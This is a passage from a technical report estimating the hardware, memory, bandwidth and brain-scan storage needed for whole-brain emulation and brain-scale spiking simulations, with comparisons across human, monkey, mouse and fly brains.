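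The Fudan group did compare its model with a real brain. It adjusted a smaller version, with 200 million neurons and about 100 inputs per neuron, until the simulated functional MRI (fMRI) signals matched Feng's. These signals measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity slowly and indirectly. For the resting brain, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. Because the group had tuned the model to those same signals, the correlation shows how well the model can fit the data but is weak evidence that it would predict new data.

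In a harder test, the person in the scanner rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures. The group worked out from the scan what input his primary visual area had received, fed that input to the model and compared the simulated activity with the scan. The correlation was 0.98 in the visual area, where the group had fitted the input, but averaged only 0.53 over the whole brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the simulated activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ones, which corresponds to about a third of the variation.

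The rating result is some evidence that activity spreads through the model realistically, but it is not a test of independent behaviour. The model's input was the person's own brain activity during the task, not the pictures, and that activity may already have contained information about how much he liked each picture. A separate statistical model, trained on his real brain activity, then converted the simulated activity into ratings. The study had only one participant and 30 trials, so it also can't show how well the method would work for other people or tasks.

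For CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, in a normal version of the model and a version with epilepsy. The normal version fires more steadily, as they expected. They report no comparison with recordings from a patient, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals.

The Fudan group also checked that their program solved its equations correctly. They placed a small separate network inside the full simulation and ran an identical copy on an ordinary processor, and the spike times matched to the millisecond. They then compared 1 ms steps with steps a thousand times shorter in a network of 1,000 neurons. The voltages differed by about 5% over one simulated second, and the error tended to grow in longer runs. They considered this acceptable because they compare the model with a new scan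 every 0.8 seconds, but an emulation would have to run without such corrections.

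## Why do memory and communication limit brain-scale simulation more than arithmetic?

Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. In the reference case, a neuron that fires has about 1,160 target synapses, and the program does roughly 10 FLOP for each. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do this arithmetic in about 12 trillionths of a second. Reaching the synapses takes far longer, because they are stored on many chips and at scattered addresses within each chip's memory.

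### The path of one spike

Golosio and colleagues describe the path a spike takes in their simulator, NEST GPU. Each neuron has a table that lists every GPU holding at least one of its targets. When the neuron fires, its GPU reads the table and sends a short number to each GPU on the list. The receiving GPU uses the number to find a local stand-in for the neuron that fired. The stand-in has its own list of connections, each with a target neuron, a strength and a delay. For each connection, the GPU adds the strength to the target's input for the time step in which the spike is due.

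Simulators usually store a synapse on the machine that holds the receiving neuron. According to *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, this reduces the data that machines exchange and lets each one build its part of the network independently. One message can then reach all of a neuron's targets on a given chip.

Sharing one copy of a spike among several synapses on the same chip saves little at brain scale. Storing the synapses of the reference case takes about 31,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the wiring is random, a neuron's 1,160 targets are spread across about 1,140 of those chips, so nearly every synapse needs its own copy of the spike. For each such synapse, the receiving chip reads one 25-byte record, does about 10 floating-point operations and moves on to an unrelated memory address.

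### How many chips the reference case needs

Ten FLOP for every 25 bytes is 0.4 FLOP per byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes per second and a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so it can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. This suits the matrix multiplications in AI programs, which use each number many times after reading it. A brain simulation uses a synapse record once after reading it and, on average, does not need it again for a second.

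The table shows how many of these chips the reference case would need to run in real time if only one resource were limiting. It also includes the same calculation for a 2026 machine, the LineShine supercomputer, using Feng and colleagues' figures for one node. Each node has 64 GB of fast memory and 512 GB of slower memory, and the peak speed given is for 64-bit arithmetic.

| Resource | Requirement | Chips with 80 GB | LineShine nodes |
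|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 to 10 | 37 to 73 |
| Bandwidth for synapse records | 2.5 petabytes per second | 750 | 310 |
| Capacity, fast memory only | 2.5 petabytes | 31,000 | 39,000 |
| Capacity, all memory | 2.5 petabytes | 31,000 | 4,300 |

The lower figures for arithmetic assume peak speed, and the higher ones assume about half of it. Even at the 1.1% of peak that CerebroSim sustained, 400 of the 80 GB chips could do the arithmetic. With 288 GB per chip, the number needed for memory capacity would fall to about 8,700, which is still far more than the arithmetic requires.

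Running the reference case at a hundredth of real speed would require a hundredth of the arithmetic per second and a hundredth of the bandwidth, but just as much memory. That much memory is attainable, though. The company xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Zanichelli and colleagues mention, has more than three times the required amount.

A machine with enough fast memory for the simulation also has more than enough bandwidth, at least in theory. Each synapse receives one spike per second on average, so each chip has to read the equivalent of its whole memory once per second. An 80 GB chip can do that in 24 milliseconds if it reads the data in order. Using slower memory reduces the number of nodes needed, as the last row shows, but leaves less spare bandwidth.

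### What scattered access does to bandwidth

Processors fetch data from memory in fixed blocks called cache lines, often 64 bytes long. In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020) assume that every scattered access to synapse data brings in a full line, even if the program needs only part of it. In the reference case, this assumption raises memory traffic from 2.5 to 6.4 petabytes per second, and the number of chips needed to supply that bandwidth from 750 to 1,900. The program must also read and write back the target neuron's input, which is stored at another address. If that takes two more full lines, supplying the bandwidth requires about 5,700 chips.

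Waiting for memory can waste even more bandwidth. If a read takes half a microsecond, a chip must keep about 26,000 64-byte reads in progress to use 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Spikes are independent, so the chip can work on several at once, but its hardware can track only a limited number of requests. Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that on a GPU-like chip, this limit and the delay of each read, rather than bandwidth, would determine how fast an integrate-and-fire network runs.

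The figure of 750 chips leaves out the memory traffic from reading each neuron's data. Each of 31,000 chips would hold about 2.75 million neurons. If each neuron has 100 bytes of data and the chip reads all of its neurons' data at every 0.1 ms step, that takes 2.75 terabytes per second, or 82% of the chip's memory bandwidth. A program can avoid most of this traffic by advancing one neuron through several time steps while its data is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, before moving to the next neuron.

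This reordering works only if no spike can arrive in the meantime, so the shortest delay in the network limits how far ahead the program can go. Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that the reordering makes an integrate-and-fire network run about three times as fast. It doesn't help a model whose shortest delay is a single time step. It also can't speed up spike delivery, since nobody knows in advance which synapses will be active.

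Scattered writes can also collide when two threads add to the same neuron's input at the same moment, and one addition may be lost. Programs often prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait for the other. Feng and colleagues avoid locks by assigning each neuron to a single thread, which handles only the spikes for its own neurons. They also gained speed by loading the next synapse record in advance. Loading further ahead was less effective because it fetched synapses that turned out to be inactive.

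### How much time real programs lose

The largest NEST run on Japan's K computer needed little arithmetic for its size. Kunkel and colleagues estimate about 10 FLOP per neuron and time step, which comes to 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per simulated second for 1.86 billion neurons. Adding 10 FLOP for each of the 5 × 10¹³ synaptic events brings the total to about 7 × 10¹⁴. K had a peak speed of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and could in principle have done that work in less than a tenth of a second, but the run took 2,482 seconds.

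Much of that time probably went into searching for synapses. NEST sent every spike to every node, where each thread had to check whether it held any targets of the neuron that fired. The network produced about 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second, and a typical thread held targets for fewer than 1% of them. If these checks had taken up the entire run, each would have lasted 0.3 microseconds, a plausible time for a few reads from main memory.

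Kunkel and colleagues also compared two versions of NEST on the same networks. Both versions made the same updates to neurons and synapses, but the newer one stored the connections more compactly and usually ran faster, especially on large machines. This is good evidence that memory access took up a substantial part of the running time. But on a single core, a small network took 35.5 seconds with either version, even though the newer one used 3.1 GB of memory instead of 5.2 GB.

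Another simulator, DPSNN, processed up to 4.1 billion synaptic events per second on clusters of up to 1,024 cores, according to *Scaling of a Large-Scale Simulation of Synchronous Slow-Wave and Asynchronous Awake-Like Activity*. That is about 4 million events per core per second, or several hundred processor cycles per event. At that rate, the reference case would need about 25 million cores to run in real time. DPSNN used 25 to 32 bytes per synapse, including all overheads, so the reference case's 25 bytes per synapse is at the low end of that range.

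More detailed neurons don't remove the problem. Cremonesi and Schürmann counted the operations and the data traffic for three published models.

| Model | FLOP per neuron per simulated second | Data moved | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, simple synapses | 2.3 × 10⁵ | 1 megabyte | 0.23 |
| Point neurons, more complex synapses | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 130 megabytes | 0.13 |
| Neurons with detailed shapes | 8.5 × 10⁹ | 31 gigabytes | 0.27 |

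The detailed model needs about 37,000 times as much arithmetic as the integrate-and-fire model, but it also moves about 31,000 times as much data. On an 18-core Intel processor, all three models were predicted to use nearly all the memory bandwidth before every core was busy. With the reordered time steps, memory bandwidth still accounted for about 60% of the detailed model's predicted running time. A level 5 emulation might therefore use its processors somewhat better than a network of point neurons, but memory would still limit its speed.

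### The growing gap between processors and memory

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the speed of moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s have grown about 3.0-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for interconnect bandwidth. Over ten years, these rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 243, memory bandwidth by about 10 and interconnect bandwidth by about 5. A program then has to do about 23 times as much arithmetic with each byte from memory to keep the processor equally busy.

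Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has about 42,400 times its speed but only 540 times its memory. The reference case needs 0.57 bytes of memory for each FLOP/s. The Earth Simulator had 0.24, less than half of what is needed, and El Capitan has 0.003, nearly 200 times too little. If these trends continue, newer machines will have more and more arithmetic speed that a brain simulation can't use.

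### Sending larger messages

Golosio and colleagues say that spike communication limits simulations of large networks of point neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues single out interconnect bandwidth. But in Cremonesi and Schürmann's predictions for small and medium-sized clusters, network bandwidth was never the main bottleneck. Latency, the time a message takes to start arriving, became the main bottleneck as the number of machines grew. Their analysis assumes that every machine receives every spike, so it may not fully apply to programs that send spikes only where they are needed.

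The reference case also suggests that the total data volume is manageable. If the wiring is random, each of the 31,000 chips receives about 3.1 billion spikes per second. At 4 bytes per spike, that is 12.5 GB per second, while a LineShine node's network can carry 200 GB per second. Sending the data in tiny pieces is harder. If the chips exchanged spikes at every 0.1 ms step, each would have about 10 spikes, or 40 bytes, for each of the others, and would have to send over 300 million messages per second.

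Feng and colleagues found that messages in CerebroSim averaged 357 bytes, whereas network links typically need packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes to approach full speed. A 357-byte message uses only about 4.4% as much of a link's bandwidth as an 8-kilobyte packet.

A program can combine messages by routing them through intermediate chips. Suppose the 31,000 chips form a grid of about 177 rows and 177 columns. Each chip sends one bundle to every other chip in its row, and those chips sort the contents and forward them along their columns. A chip then sends about 350 bundles of around 7 kilobytes instead of about 31,000 messages of 40 bytes. However, most spikes cross the network twice. CerebroSim uses a similar method, which worked best with three dimensions instead of two.

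Biological delays give a program more time to combine and send messages. If every spike takes at least 1.5 ms to reach its target, as in the network that Kunkel and colleagues used, the machines need to exchange spikes only once every 15 time steps. CerebroSim has a different delay for each connection, with an average of 76 steps and a minimum of one. It sends the spikes that are due soonest first and uses spare time to send the others while the processors continue computing. Each spike still takes effect at the correct step, so the results don't change.

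Together, these methods made CerebroSim 59% to 262% faster than a version using standard communication routines. Part of the gain came from less searching, because the standard routine delivered every spike to all processes. In the simulation on 18,432 nodes, each of the 295,000 processes had only about 19,000 recipients on average.

Overlapping communication with computation is harder when each node has less to compute. When the team ran half the brain model on the full 18,432 nodes, scaling efficiency fell to 71% because the nodes had too little other work to do while messages travelled. This also limits how much adding machines can speed up an emulation. Direct electrical contacts between neurons are a further problem because they have no delay during which a program could send messages.

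### Placing connected neurons together

Random wiring is the worst case for communication. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* suggests using the brain's hierarchical organisation to limit how many nodes communicate. According to Kunkel and colleagues, a cortical neuron receives about half of its inputs from the surrounding patch of roughly 100,000 neurons. Placing each patch on one chip would therefore keep about half of the spike deliveries off the network. The saving would be larger if the remaining targets were also concentrated on a few chips.

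This method suits an emulation well because it depends on the brain's real wiring rather than a random rule. However, some regions fire more than others, so the chips that hold them have more work and can slow down the entire simulation. NEST instead assigns neurons to processors in turn, which balances the work but does not account for which neurons connect. Golosio and colleagues placed each area of a model of monkey visual cortex on its own GPU, but they did not test how much faster this made the simulation.

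### Storing fewer indexes and regenerating synapses

A simulator needs an index to find the synapses that receive an incoming spike. In a common storage format, every process keeps an entry for every neuron in the network, even those with no targets on that process. With 86 billion neurons and 8 bytes per entry, the index would take 688 GB per process, more than the total memory of a LineShine node. The NEST version on K used a much smaller table, with about a third of a byte per neuron on each thread. Even that would take 28 GB per thread at human scale, and K had 2 GB per thread.

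CerebroSim's compressed index keeps entries only for neurons with local targets, which cut memory use to 65% in the team's 144-node test. The saving could be larger for the whole brain, where each process holds targets for a smaller share of the neurons. An emulation could also use this method because it keeps every connection.

Regenerating the synapses saves much more memory. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called a seed. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim can derive the seed from the neuron's number and other stored settings, recompute the targets, strengths and delays of its synapses, and discard them after delivering the spike. In the same test, this reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original amount. If that ratio held for the reference case, the synapses would fit on about 6,800 chips with 80 GB each instead of 31,000.

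Regeneration uses less memory in exchange for more arithmetic, and brain simulations have arithmetic capacity to spare. Feng and colleagues designed their generator around the processor's matrix unit and report that it has a negligible effect on total running time.

### Why regeneration fails for an emulation

A scanned person's connections grew through development and experience, so a seed could reproduce them only by luck. A 64-bit seed can start about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different sequences, but two synapses, each with a target among 86 billion neurons, have about 7.4 × 10²¹ possible pairs of targets. Most pairs therefore have no matching seed, and a single neuron in the reference case has 1,160 targets. A seed long enough to make a match possible would take up roughly as much space as the list of targets it replaced.

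Even in a network with random wiring, regenerating a synapse after learning has changed it would restore its initial strength and erase what the network has learned. The program could still regenerate each synapse's target and store only its current strength. At 4 bytes each, 10¹⁴ strengths would take 0.4 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 5,000 chips. An emulation would save less, because it would also have to store which neurons the person's synapses connect to. If it could form new connections, as real brains do, it would have to store those too.

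Some parts of a brain might work equally well with any wiring that has the right statistics. If experiments showed this, an emulation could regenerate the wiring of those parts from the statistics and store only the rest. The saving would depend on how many synapses those parts contain. Regenerating the whole cerebellum, for example, would save only about 5% of the synapse memory in the reference case. For the remaining synapses, an emulation would rely on ordinary data compression, which saves space only where the person's wiring has regular patterns.

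## How much data does a brain scan produce, and how much does the running model need?

An emulation has to store the actual connections between one person's neurons, which have to come from a scan. In the usual method, technicians preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into very thin sections and image them with electron microscopes. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them. The images take up far more storage than the resulting wiring diagram.

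### The size of the raw images

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a chemical synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers who map the brain's wiring therefore usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels of 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 2 bytes per voxel, which gives 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of their estimate for all the digital storage in the world. A scan completed in a year would produce about 600 terabits per second.

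| Voxel width | Colour channels | Size of scan | Data rate over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 1 | 2.4 zettabytes | 610 terabits per second |
| 10 nm | 30 | 72 zettabytes | 18,000 terabits per second |
| 20 nm | 1 | 300 exabytes | 76 terabits per second |
| 25 nm | 1 | 154 exabytes | 39 terabits per second |
| 300 nm | 1 | 89 petabytes | 0.02 terabits per second |

Doubling the width of the voxels cuts the data to an eighth, and halving it increases the data eightfold. This matters for electrical synapses, whose gap is only 2 to 4 nanometres wide. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that resolving the gap would take 1-nanometre voxels, and so a thousand times as much data. Labelling the proteins in these synapses would avoid most of that increase. LICONN, a method that swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, has already revealed some electrical synapses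 this way.

Each colour channel shows a different kind of molecule, and adding channels at full resolution multiplies the data. But some channels may not need 10-nanometre voxels. If 29 of the 30 channels used 50-nanometre voxels, together they would add less than a quarter to the size of a scan with a single 10-nanometre channel.

The last row of the table matches the resolution of SYNAPSE, an X-ray project to image a whole human brain, though not its individual synapses. SYNAPSE's storage estimate is about an exabyte per brain, roughly ten times the table's figure. The difference may come from raw measurements and intermediate files, so counting only the finished voxels can underestimate the storage a project needs.

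The data rate is high mainly because so many microscopes would have to run at once. An electron microscope with 91 beams images up to 200 million voxels per second on average, including downtime. Finishing the scan in a year would take about 190,000 of these microscopes, each producing 3.2 gigabits per second. For comparison, experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, produce about 8,000 terabits per second and filter that down to 400. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that bandwidth need not prevent a one-year scan if the microscopes compress their data and the data is processed nearby.

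### Real samples as a check

The largest human sample imaged in enough detail to trace all its neurons is H01, a piece of cortex that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. Its volume is 1.05 cubic millimetres, and the images take up 1.4 petabytes. At the same amount of data per cubic millimetre, images of a whole brain would take up 1.6 zettabytes.

The MICrONS sample of mouse cortex contains about 100,000 neurons in about a cubic millimetre, and its data reaches petabyte scale. *Denoising-based Image Compression for Connectomics* (Shapson-Coe, Schalek and colleagues, 2021) gives a general figure of about a petabyte per cubic millimetre, which implies 1.2 zettabytes for a human brain.

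These estimates are lower than 2.4 zettabytes partly because electron microscope images often use one byte per voxel. At one byte per voxel, the 10-nanometre scan would also take 1.2 zettabytes. The paper estimate therefore agrees with the real datasets to within a factor of two.

### What compression saves and what it loses

Much of the data in an electron microscope image is random noise, which is hard to compress. Shapson-Coe and colleagues remove the noise with machine learning and then compress the images with a standard image format. This makes the images up to 17 times smaller with negligible loss of tracing accuracy.

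In *EM-Compressor*, Li, Park and colleagues (2024) compressed images by a factor of 128 with a pair of neural networks. One network turns each image into a small grid of numbers, and the other redraws the image from the grid. They trained the pair on seven small blocks of H01 and tested it on two others, which together contain about a gigabyte of H01's 1.4 petabytes. A separate program, trained on uncompressed images, then outlined the cell membranes and separated the cells in the redrawn images. It did not perform significantly worse on these than on the originals. Standard formats did just as well up to a factor of 8 but worse at higher compression.

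At 128-fold compression, an image of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 262,144 bytes to 2,048. In one of the versions tested, each patch of 8 by 8 pixels is stored as a single number with 16 possible values. The second network fills in the rest from what it learned in training. That training partly rewards images that look real, so fine texture in a reconstructed image may look convincing but be wrong.

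Li and colleagues accept this loss because their goal is to separate cells. They did not test whether the redrawn images still show synapses accurately, which an emulation would also need. They also scored flat images, whereas tracing follows a fibre through a long stack of them. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 sections. If compression caused one extra tracing error per 10,000 images, that fibre would have about five extra errors.

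*Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics via VQ-VAE* (2025) describes a later method that separates cells in 2D images compressed up to 1,024-fold. The paper also tests how well synapses and mitochondria can be detected, which earlier work had not done on highly compressed images. Its software can redraw chosen regions in more detail, for example to examine vesicles, the tiny packets of transmitter inside a synapse. But the network generates any detail missing from the stored data, so that detail may be wrong even if it looks sharp.

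Large commercial data centres can hold up to several exabytes, so an uncompressed scan of 1.2 zettabytes would fill hundreds of them. Compression would reduce it to 71 exabytes at 17-fold, 9.4 at 128-fold and 1.2 at 1,024-fold. Backups would add two to three times that amount. At 128-fold compression, a few very large data centres could store a human brain scan, if the compressed images are good enough.

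### The smallest model that could run

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the running model needs a database of the brain's low-level structure and the local rules by which its state changes. It does not need the scan images. If the model uses point neurons and fixed synapses, most of the database is a list of which neurons connect and how strongly.

A list of the connections that exist between neurons takes far less storage than a table with one bit for every possible pair, because nearly all the table's entries would be zero. *Cellular computation and cognition* calculates that the table would take 10²⁰ bits, or 12.5 exabytes, for the 10 billion neurons it assumes for human cortex.

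If the list groups synapses by the neuron that sends the spike, each entry only has to identify the receiving neuron. With 86 billion neurons, each identifier takes 37 bits. Adding 5 bits for the strength brings each synapse to 42 bits. The total for 10¹⁴ synapses is 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 0.53 petabytes, which is about a fifth of the 2.5 petabytes in the reference case. The reference case is larger partly because programs usually store whole bytes to avoid the extra work of packing and unpacking odd numbers of bits.

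The total depends heavily on the synapse count. The 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex would need 0.86 petabytes at 42 bits each, and 10¹⁵ synapses would need 5.3 petabytes. A model with 10,000 compartments per neuron would also have to store each synapse's compartment. That adds 14 bits per synapse, or 0.18 petabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses.

*On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the storage for an anatomical database in whole bytes. It allows five bytes for a neuron's number and two for the number of a contact point on that neuron. The smallest entry for a synapse takes 9 bytes, and the largest, which includes the position and size of both sides of the synapse, takes 46. The total for 10¹⁴ synapses is 0.9 to 4.6 petabytes. A point-neuron model could discard the positions and sizes after using them to calculate delays and strengths before the run starts.

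### How many bits does a synapse's strength need?

The 5 bits come from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), a study of rat hippocampus. The size of a spine is closely related to the strength of its synapse. When one axon contacts two spines on the same dendrite, both synapses have had the same history of incoming and outgoing spikes, so the two spines should be the same size if the brain sets strengths precisely.

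Bartol and colleagues compared 17 such pairs from three animals and found that the volumes typically varied by about 8% within a pair. The largest of all the spines had 60 times the volume of the smallest. They calculated that this range has room for 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time, which corresponds to 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gave 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

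Seventeen pairs is a small sample, and later work gives lower values. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals and brain areas, or roughly 4 to 10 distinguishable states. It gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in rat hippocampus and attributes the difference from earlier results to a different way of estimating information.

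This disagreement has little effect on the size of the model, because addresses take up most of the space. Using 2 bits instead of 5 would reduce the total from 0.53 to 0.49 petabytes.

But an emulation that learns would probably need more than 5 bits per synapse. With 26 sizes spread evenly over a 60-fold range, each step is a change of about 17%. Ordinary rounding would erase any smaller change, so the program would need to store strengths more precisely or round them randomly. Each extra byte per synapse adds 0.1 petabytes.

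### Savings from local wiring

A 37-bit address can point to any neuron in the brain, but many connections are local and could use shorter addresses. If half of a neuron's connections stay within a patch of 100,000 neurons, those need only 17 bits each. Including one extra bit per address to mark its length, the average address falls to 28 bits and the whole model shrinks to 0.41 petabytes.

Geometry limits the choice further, because a new synapse on a spine can form only where an axon passes within a spine's length of a dendrite. *Has the Brain Maximized its Information Storage Capacity?* uses the share of these places that hold a synapse, called the filling fraction, to calculate how much information the wiring contains. If one place in five holds a synapse, recording which ones do takes about 3.6 bits per synapse.

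That result fits with *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, which cites estimates of 5 to 10 bits per synapse to store both its wiring and its strength. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would need only 0.06 to 0.13 petabytes.

But this shorter code works only if the program also stores the path of every axon and dendrite. In the reference case, the code saves about 5 kilobytes of addresses per neuron. Describing a neuron's shape with 1,000 points, each with three two-byte coordinates, would take 6 kilobytes and cancel the saving. The method would work better for a cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses, where it saves about 42 kilobytes, or for a compartment model that has to store the shapes anyway.

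Estimates of the brain's memory capacity can be even lower. *Grandmother cells* divides the raw figure by ten to allow for redundancy, leaving about one bit per synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between what an observer could read directly from a synapse and what a network can store and later recall. An emulation has to copy the synapse's state whether or not the brain could recall anything from it, so memory capacity is the wrong measure of how much storage an emulation needs.

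### Why the scan is a million times larger

The 2.4-zettabyte scan is about a million times the size of the reference case and 4.6 million times the size of the 42-bit model. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain has 12 cubic micrometres of tissue per synapse, which the scan records as 12 million voxels. These take up 24 megabytes, compared with 25 bytes per synapse in the reference case.

Most of those voxels show the insides of cells and the membranes between them. The software needs these voxels to trace each fibre from the synapse back to its cell body, after which a single address can replace the path.

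H01 shows a similar gap. Software found about 150 million synapses in its 1.4 petabytes of images. At 25 bytes each, they would fit in 3.75 gigabytes, about 370,000 times less than the images take up.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough raw data to show vesicles and other structures inside cells, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. Better software could also correct tracing errors later, but only if the images still exist. Some methods destroy each layer of tissue as they image it, which makes a second scan impossible. Others keep the sections, so researchers can image selected regions again.

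Stored scans might also supply information that the original project didn't extract. The LICONN team trained a program to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone. If similar programs work for more proteins, stored scans could provide some of the molecular data that a more detailed model needs.

### The compute needed to trace the neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the makers of H01 used thousands of Google's AI chips for the automated tracing, but without a running time, we can't use that figure to estimate the compute needed to trace a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call for researchers to report FLOP per cubic micrometre, because the field has no standard way to compare methods.

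The compute needed for tracing can be estimated roughly from the structure of a typical tracing network, which passes small filters over the images. One layer with 3 × 3 × 3 filters, 32 input channels and 32 output channels takes about 55,000 FLOP per voxel. A network with 2 to 18 such layers therefore takes 10⁵ to 10⁶ FLOP per voxel, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a whole brain. The same amount of arithmetic could run the reference case in real time for about 860 to 8,600 years.

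Tracing neurons suits AI chips much better than simulating the brain does. If an H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, tracing would take roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s one year. That range includes the 31,000 chips the reference case needs for its memory. Larger voxels would reduce the work, and so would tracing neurons from compressed data, which is an aim of the 1,024-fold method. Methods that pass over the same tissue many times would increase it.

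Automated tracing also leaves errors. In H01, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, an AI system from 2025, reportedly makes correction 84 times faster on high-quality images, but that would still leave 3.6 billion hours. A human scan is therefore practical only if software does nearly all the correcting. The estimate above doesn't include the computing this would take.

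### The unknown cost of fitting the model

A wiring diagram leaves out some of the numbers that a model needs. Researchers set these by running the model, comparing its activity with recordings and adjusting it until the two agree. The amount of computation needed for each run is known. A thousand simulated hours of the reference case would take 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, far less than tracing. But there is no reliable estimate of how many runs a human brain would need, and a more detailed model would need more computation for each one.

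The number of runs depends partly on how many values researchers have to find separately. If neurons of the same type can share most of their values, researchers could fit small circuits and reuse the results across the brain. The search could be far larger if each neuron needs its own values. If several sets of values match the recordings equally well, more computing would not identify the right one.

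For a human brain, most of the recordings needed for such a comparison don't exist. One study with modern probes recorded 596 neurons in eight surgical patients, at most about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably remain impossible. If so, modellers would have to predict most of the missing values from the scan, using rules learned from other tissue or other animals. The resources needed to find those rules are also unknown.

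## What do fly, mouse and monkey brains need?

In small animals, researchers can collect much of the data they lack for humans. They have mapped the connections of a whole fruit fly brain and recorded activity in about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain at the level of single neurons. Emulating a small brain also takes far less hardware, so researchers could use small brains to test levels of detail that no existing computer could run for a human brain.

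The table multiplies each brain's neuron count by the per-neuron figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the mouse. These range from 0.3 million FLOP/s and 15 kilobytes for point neurons to 4 million FLOP/s and 30 kilobytes for five-compartment neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 6,200 | 20 | 9 × 10⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁹ | 4.5 to 9 MB |
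| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 360 | 4 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹¹ | 2 to 4 GB |
| Mouse | 70 million | 210 to 230 billion | 3,000 to 3,300 | 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 to 2 TB |
| Marmoset | 0.64 billion | 1 to 4 trillion | 2,000 to 6,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10 to 19 TB |
| Macaque | 6 billion | 13 to 45 trillion | 2,000 to 7,500 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 90 to 180 TB |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 1,200 to 12,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1,300 to 2,600 TB |

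The worm and fly counts come from the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025's *Research Report*, which also gives a synapse density of about 500 million per cubic millimetre for the mouse. The synapse totals for the two monkeys are rough estimates, based on assumed brain volumes of 8 and 90 cubic centimetres and an assumed density between that of the human sample H01 (about 140 million per cubic millimetre) and that of the mouse.

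### Why the cost follows synapses more than neurons

A fly has about 470 times as many neurons as a roundworm but 8,000 times as many synapses. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly and 4,400 times as many synapses. The memory an emulation needs is almost proportional to the number of synapses. At the reference case's 25 bytes per synapse, a fly's synapses take 1.25 GB and a mouse's take 5.5 TB. At 100 bytes per neuron, the neurons would add only 14 MB for the fly and 7 GB for the mouse.

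Because the table scales by number of neurons, it allows 5 to 10 bytes for each mouse synapse but 40 to 80 for each fly synapse. The fly's memory figure is therefore probably too high relative to the mouse's.

Hardware with a fixed number of synapses shows the same imbalance. Intel's Hala Point machine has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses built into its chips. That is enough neurons for 16 mouse brains but enough synapses for only a little over half of one.

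The amount of compute needed depends on how the program updates its synapses. Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist who builds large brain models, estimated that synaptic input takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as updating the cell body, because connections far outnumber neurons (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019)). The estimate holds if a synapse takes about as much work per second as a neuron. Updating every synapse in a mouse brain every 0.1 ms, at 10 FLOP per update, would take 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 8,000 times as much as updating the point neurons.

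If the program instead updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once per second on average, the synapses take 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about as much as the 2.8 × 10¹² for the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues must assume some saving of this kind in their estimate of 0.1 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, because even one FLOP per synapse at every 0.1 ms step would take 2.2 petaFLOP/s.

### The fruit fly

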